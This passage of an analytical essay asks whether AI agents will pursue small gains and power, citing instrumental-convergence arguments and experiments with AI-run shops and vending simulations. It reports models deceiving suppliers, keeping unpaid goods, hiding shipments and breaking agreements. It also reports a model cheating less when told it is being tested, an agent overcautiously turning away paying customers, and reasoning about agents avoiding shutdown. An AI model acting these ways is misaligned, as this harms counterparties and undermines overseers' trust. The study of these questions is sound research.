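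Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations also pursue goals, do things that no individual could do, and benefit from money and influence no matter what they sell. By the same reasoning, they should be on course to take control of the future. Few people believe this, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

The natural reply is that corporations differ from AI because people run them, because they aren't smart enough, or because they don't pursue their goals coherently enough. Grace answers that the case against AI must then include the conditions that corporations fail to meet and show that AI systems will meet them. She doesn't claim that AI is as safe as a corporation, and she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

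Whether an AI agent acts on small gains depends most on how coherent it is. A perfect maximizer would take any action that improved its expected result at all, but no physical system can do all the necessary calculation. Grace calls systems that push toward a goal without maximizing anything "pseudo-agents". A thermostat is a very simple one, and a better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system much closer to a maximizer might renovate the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. How close AI systems will come to maximizing, and how close they would have to come to be dangerous, are empirical questions.

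Buyers may not want an AI system that pursues a goal by every available means. Grace observes that employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. An AI system could plan and forecast to make Walmart profitable without searching for every possible way to increase profit. Walmart's human managers arguably work this way already, and the supermarket chains that charged the same price for a product in every store did too.

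### What a company can't do that one mind could

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, rejects the comparison between the two, arguing that a company outperforms its members only at work it can divide among them. Boeing's engineers can together design a far better airliner than any one of them could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it could have played little better than its strongest player.

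According to Arbital, business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, because there is no known way to combine many people's judgment into one excellent strategy. An employee can therefore often see a better plan than the one the company is following. Arbital also claims that companies pursue survival inconsistently and that their executives are sometimes lazy even when they face competition. If Arbital is right, firms miss many of these gains because of the limits of groups, which a single capable machine would not have.

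Some of the evidence on firms fits this explanation. For six months, Bing's managers did not act on an employee's idea worth over $100 million a year, and mine owners needed their union's consent to reorganize repairs. But Paul Feldman ran his bagel business alone and still missed about $25,000 a year by charging too little, and Kenyan shopkeepers watched themselves lose sales. A goal-seeker can therefore miss large gains even when it works alone.

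Arbital also lists advantages that a machine might have over any company. It could improve its own algorithms, think faster than people, solve problems that need one very large mind, and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. These are good reasons to doubt that advanced AI will be as limited as a company. But they describe what a machine could do, and Arbital's example is an imaginary machine that cares only about making paperclips. Grace says we have to investigate whether developers will build anything that single-minded.

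### Whether anyone has proved that AI will seek power

Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. He also describes a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue something, such as power, so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence don't establish this claim.

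One defense is that developers may accidentally give AI systems the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees this can happen but asks how wrong the goals would be. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. A catastrophe would require a system that cared far too little about whether it disempowered people, or cared so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway.

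Another defense is a mathematical proof. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that in a simple model, agents do better to keep their options open under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign three different values to the three states, and in four of them the best state is in the room, so a maximizer would avoid shutting down.

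Thorstad suggests that the most natural way to apply this theorem to real AI is to say that an agent willing to shut down got lucky, because most rearrangements of its values would have made it resist. He replies that an agent acts on the values it has, and that counting rearrangements doesn't tell us which values training is likely to produce. To show how unreliable the counting is, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The theorem then implies that most agents would go to Dreamland. If a sensible agent would consider counting sheep there no better than being shut down, the number of states is not a good guide to its behavior.

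The theorem also doesn't measure how much an agent gains by keeping its options open. If the three states in the example are worth 100, 99.9 and 99.8, an agent that shuts down loses at most 0.2 percent. A maximizer would still avoid shutdown in four of the six cases, but a near-maximizer that accepts a 1 percent loss might shut down in any of the six.

Thorstad's criticism shows that these arguments are incomplete, not that the danger is small. Even if most agents never sought power over people, a few that did might be enough to cause a disaster. His evidence from language models is also limited. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. That is reassuring about how a model responds when somebody spells out an extreme plan, but less so about how it behaves while working for months to meet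 a target.

### A $2,000 gain and the cost of thinking

Suppose a company could recover $2,000 by checking five years of delivery invoices for overcharges. The check would take its staff 100 hours at $50 an hour, or $5,000, so it would not be worth doing. If an AI agent could do the same work with $20 of computing, the company would gain $1,980.

The difference is even greater if the company doesn't know where the savings are. Suppose only one search in 50 turns up $2,000. The agent would spend $1,000 on computing for each success and come out $1,000 ahead, whereas the staff would spend $250,000. At these prices, the agent breaks even if one search in 100 succeeds. This matters because decision cost, including the cost of searches that found nothing, was often the best defense of firms that passed up small gains.

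Many copies of an agent could also share the cost of a search. If one copy finds a way to save $2 a year at a small shop, the saving covers barely a tenth of the computing cost. If 10,000 copies each run a shop and adopt the same change at no extra cost, together they save $20,000 a year.

But computing replaces only the thinking, and employees may still have to carry out or check what the agent proposes. Claiming the refund would cost $2,400 if 60 employees each had to spend an hour correcting delivery records at $40 an hour, so the company should still leave it unclaimed. If a manager spent three hours checking each of the agent's 50 proposals, at $100 an hour, finding one good idea would take $15,000 of her time. An AI inside a company will therefore pass up many small gains unless the company lets it act without review.

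Grace gives a similar example about people who are quick at mental arithmetic. She guesses that they buy cheaper groceries but don't make much better decisions about large sums, because anyone would get out a calculator for those. Making thinking easier should change small decisions most. She also notes that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it required nothing of her, but it would require so much that she never considers it. An AI agent might easily calculate the value of lobbying or buying a rival, but it would still have to pay the lobbyist or the rival's owners.

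Computing can also cost more than the gains it helps find. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described seven agents that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they ran up about $2,800 in computing charges, nearly eight times what they spent on everything else, and had no revenue.

### Obstacles that cheap thinking leaves in place

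#### Ignorance

An agent can read every supplier's price list, so it would probably have found the cheaper card-payment contract. But it can't look up how many bagels would sell at an untried price such as $1.30. It would have to charge that price and wait, as Feldman would have. A thousand copies running a thousand shops could try different prices and pool the results within a week, which no single shopkeeper can do. But the copies might all overlook the same possibility, whereas a thousand different shopkeepers would overlook different ones. An AI inside a factory depends on what people tell it, and a worker who loses money by using a new tool can mislead it as easily as they can mislead the owner.

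#### Agency conflict

An AI agent working alone does not have to persuade colleagues or give up weekends, but its aims can still conflict with its owner's. If training leaves the agent with some aim besides profit, it may pass up the owner's gains to serve that aim, as a manager might. To the owner, this looks like a failure to take small gains, even if the agent takes every gain by its own standard.

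Copies of an AI agent that share a goal would have no reason to hide information from each other. But if an owner judges each copy by its own shop's profit, the copies have different goals even though they run the same software. An AI inside a company would also still have to deal with people who benefit from the way things are.

#### Satisfaction with results

Software doesn't get tired of looking for savings, but its developers or users can give it an aspiration level. An agent told to save $10,000 could stop once it had done so, while one told to save as much as possible would have no obvious stopping point. In a town of human shopkeepers, somebody is usually having a bad year and still has a reason to look for savings, but if every copy of an agent had the same stopping rule, none would keep searching after the others stopped.

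#### Law and rivals

Arbital notes that an executive who committed a crime for the company would bear the risk personally, while much of the benefit would go to others. An AI agent can't go to prison, so this restraint is weaker for an agent unless its training or its owner supplies another. Rivals would still limit what it could gain by raising prices. But if copies of one agent ran all the competing shops in a town, they might stop competing and margins might rise, as they did when neighboring German petrol stations adopted pricing software. Arbital also considers an AI that gets so far ahead of its rivals that it no longer has to bargain with anyone. No company is in that position, so we can't use the evidence on firms to predict what would happen.

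#### Slow selection

A firm whose capital grows 1 percent a year faster than a rival's needs more than two centuries to build a tenfold lead. A developer can compare two versions of an AI agent, keep the better one and replace every copy within a day. The developer can also train agents by rewarding profitable decisions directly. Selection among AI agents could therefore be much faster than selection among firms, although developers would still need many tests to distinguish small differences from random variation. Developers and their customers determine which traits are selected. If customers prefer agents that follow rules, as Grace expects, faster selection could produce agents that pass up more gains.

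### The shopkeeper that gave discounts

AI agents have been running small businesses long enough to allow a rough check on these expectations. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Claude was told to make a profit but lost money, as Anthropic describes in *Project Vend* (2025).

When a customer offered the agent $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a refrigerator where employees could get the same drink free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a piece of citrus fruit. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount, although they made up almost all its customers. When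 someone questioned this, it announced a plan to end discounts but resumed them within days.

The effort of making a decision can't explain why the agent didn't buy a $15 drink for someone offering $100. The agent also knew about the discount problem, because customers had explained it. Anthropic suggested that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. That resembles an agency conflict in which an employee would rather please customers than make money for the owner.

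Anthropic later switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. In a December follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), the company reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from a more capable model.

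Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic made another AI agent chief executive and had it set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The manager used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots, so it was less likely to catch the shopkeeper's mistakes.

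The agents also nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance. They hadn't checked whether it was legal, and they canceled when a staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs also runs simulations, which let it compare many models under the same conditions. In the original version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that went badly wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant.

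Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder test. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. The agent is told that only its final bank balance counts.

| Developer | Model, from oldest to newest | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
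| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |

GPT-6 Astra has done best, with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs found that the most successful models kept working at a steady rate all year and got good prices, either by haggling persistently with suppliers or by finding cheaper ones. Haggling saves a little on each item, and the savings add up over many purchases. If an agent buys 10,000 drinks in a year, paying 5 cents less for each saves $500, as much as it started with.

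Some agents pursued these savings dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms suppliers had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Many firms would have stopped short of this because an employee was unwilling to lie or feared the consequences.

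In another version, agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which every agent paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Sol gave up 1 cent of a 65-cent margin to take its rival's customers, so the gain was not small even though the price cut was. Opus 5 went on to break 11 agreements of its own, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

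None of this evidence measures what share of all small gains the agents took. Andon Labs reports a margin of $1,074 either way around GPT-6 Astra's average balance, or about 7 percent, so no one could tell from the leaderboard if an agent had raised its profit by another 1 percent.

### Fifteen businesses that lost money

In late 2026, Andon Labs ran *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three newer models each started five online businesses of their own invention. Each business had $1,000 in real money, a bank account and 77 hours to make a profit (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

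| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra won by doing very little, and a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. Faisal says Astra spent only $65 on advertising for each business. It wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for the businesses it ran, and it turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that Andon Labs thought Astra's decision to do almost nothing came more from pessimism than from data.

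Fable worked hard for sales but missed a large gain. Its businesses spent about $156 for every sale, and the average sale brought in $63. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640, and its five businesses together would have lost only about $70 before any extra cost of filling the orders.

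The time limit favored caution. A new website may take months to repay its costs, so an agent that cares only about the next 77 hours has little reason to build one. Grace makes the same point about resources in general, noting that someone who wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for better equipment. Andon Labs' longer-running shops have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers a promising start in Stockholm, while Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to an account of a shop with no customers.

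### Being able to take a gain and being disposed to

An agent may be able to find and take small gains with little effort without being disposed to do so. This ability seems likely to become common as models improve. The disposition depends on training and instructions, so it won't necessarily increase at the same rate.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 made less money in the vending simulation than Opus 5, and the newer Fable 5.2 came only 12th. According to a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Fable knew it was in a test and remembered details from the paper describing the simulation. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It placed small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it didn't haggle hard. Since Fable could recall how the simulation calculated demand, it could surely have worked out that larger orders were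 cheaper.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a more direct sign of this difference. In a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behavior, the figure fell to 7 percent. The sentence didn't make the shortcut any harder to find. The same change had little effect on the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without the sentence and 53 percent with it. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it covers only one such task.

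The vending simulations also can't show whether agents would pursue money as a subgoal, because their instructions are to make money. An agent that haggles over every bottle may be doing what its owner asked. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent with an unrelated goal, such as transcribing an archive, would also try to get money or computing power to help it reach that goal.

Researchers could test this more thoroughly than anyone has been able to test firms. They could give thousands of copies of an agent the archive task and offer each a chance to get a larger computing budget. By varying how much the budget would help, what the agent would have to give up to get it, and whether the agent was already ahead of schedule, they could distinguish a maximizer from a near-maximizer or a satisficer. They would need about 36 runs in each group to reliably detect a difference as large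 as the one between 34 and 7 percent, and about 40,000 to detect a change from 50 to 51 percent.

Experiments on AI agents are easy to repeat, but repetition won't help if the agent recognizes the experiment. A model that behaves differently when it expects to be tested could ignore small gains in every run and still act on them in ordinary jobs. Researchers would then need records of what agents do in those jobs, where, as with firms, nobody controls which gains are available.
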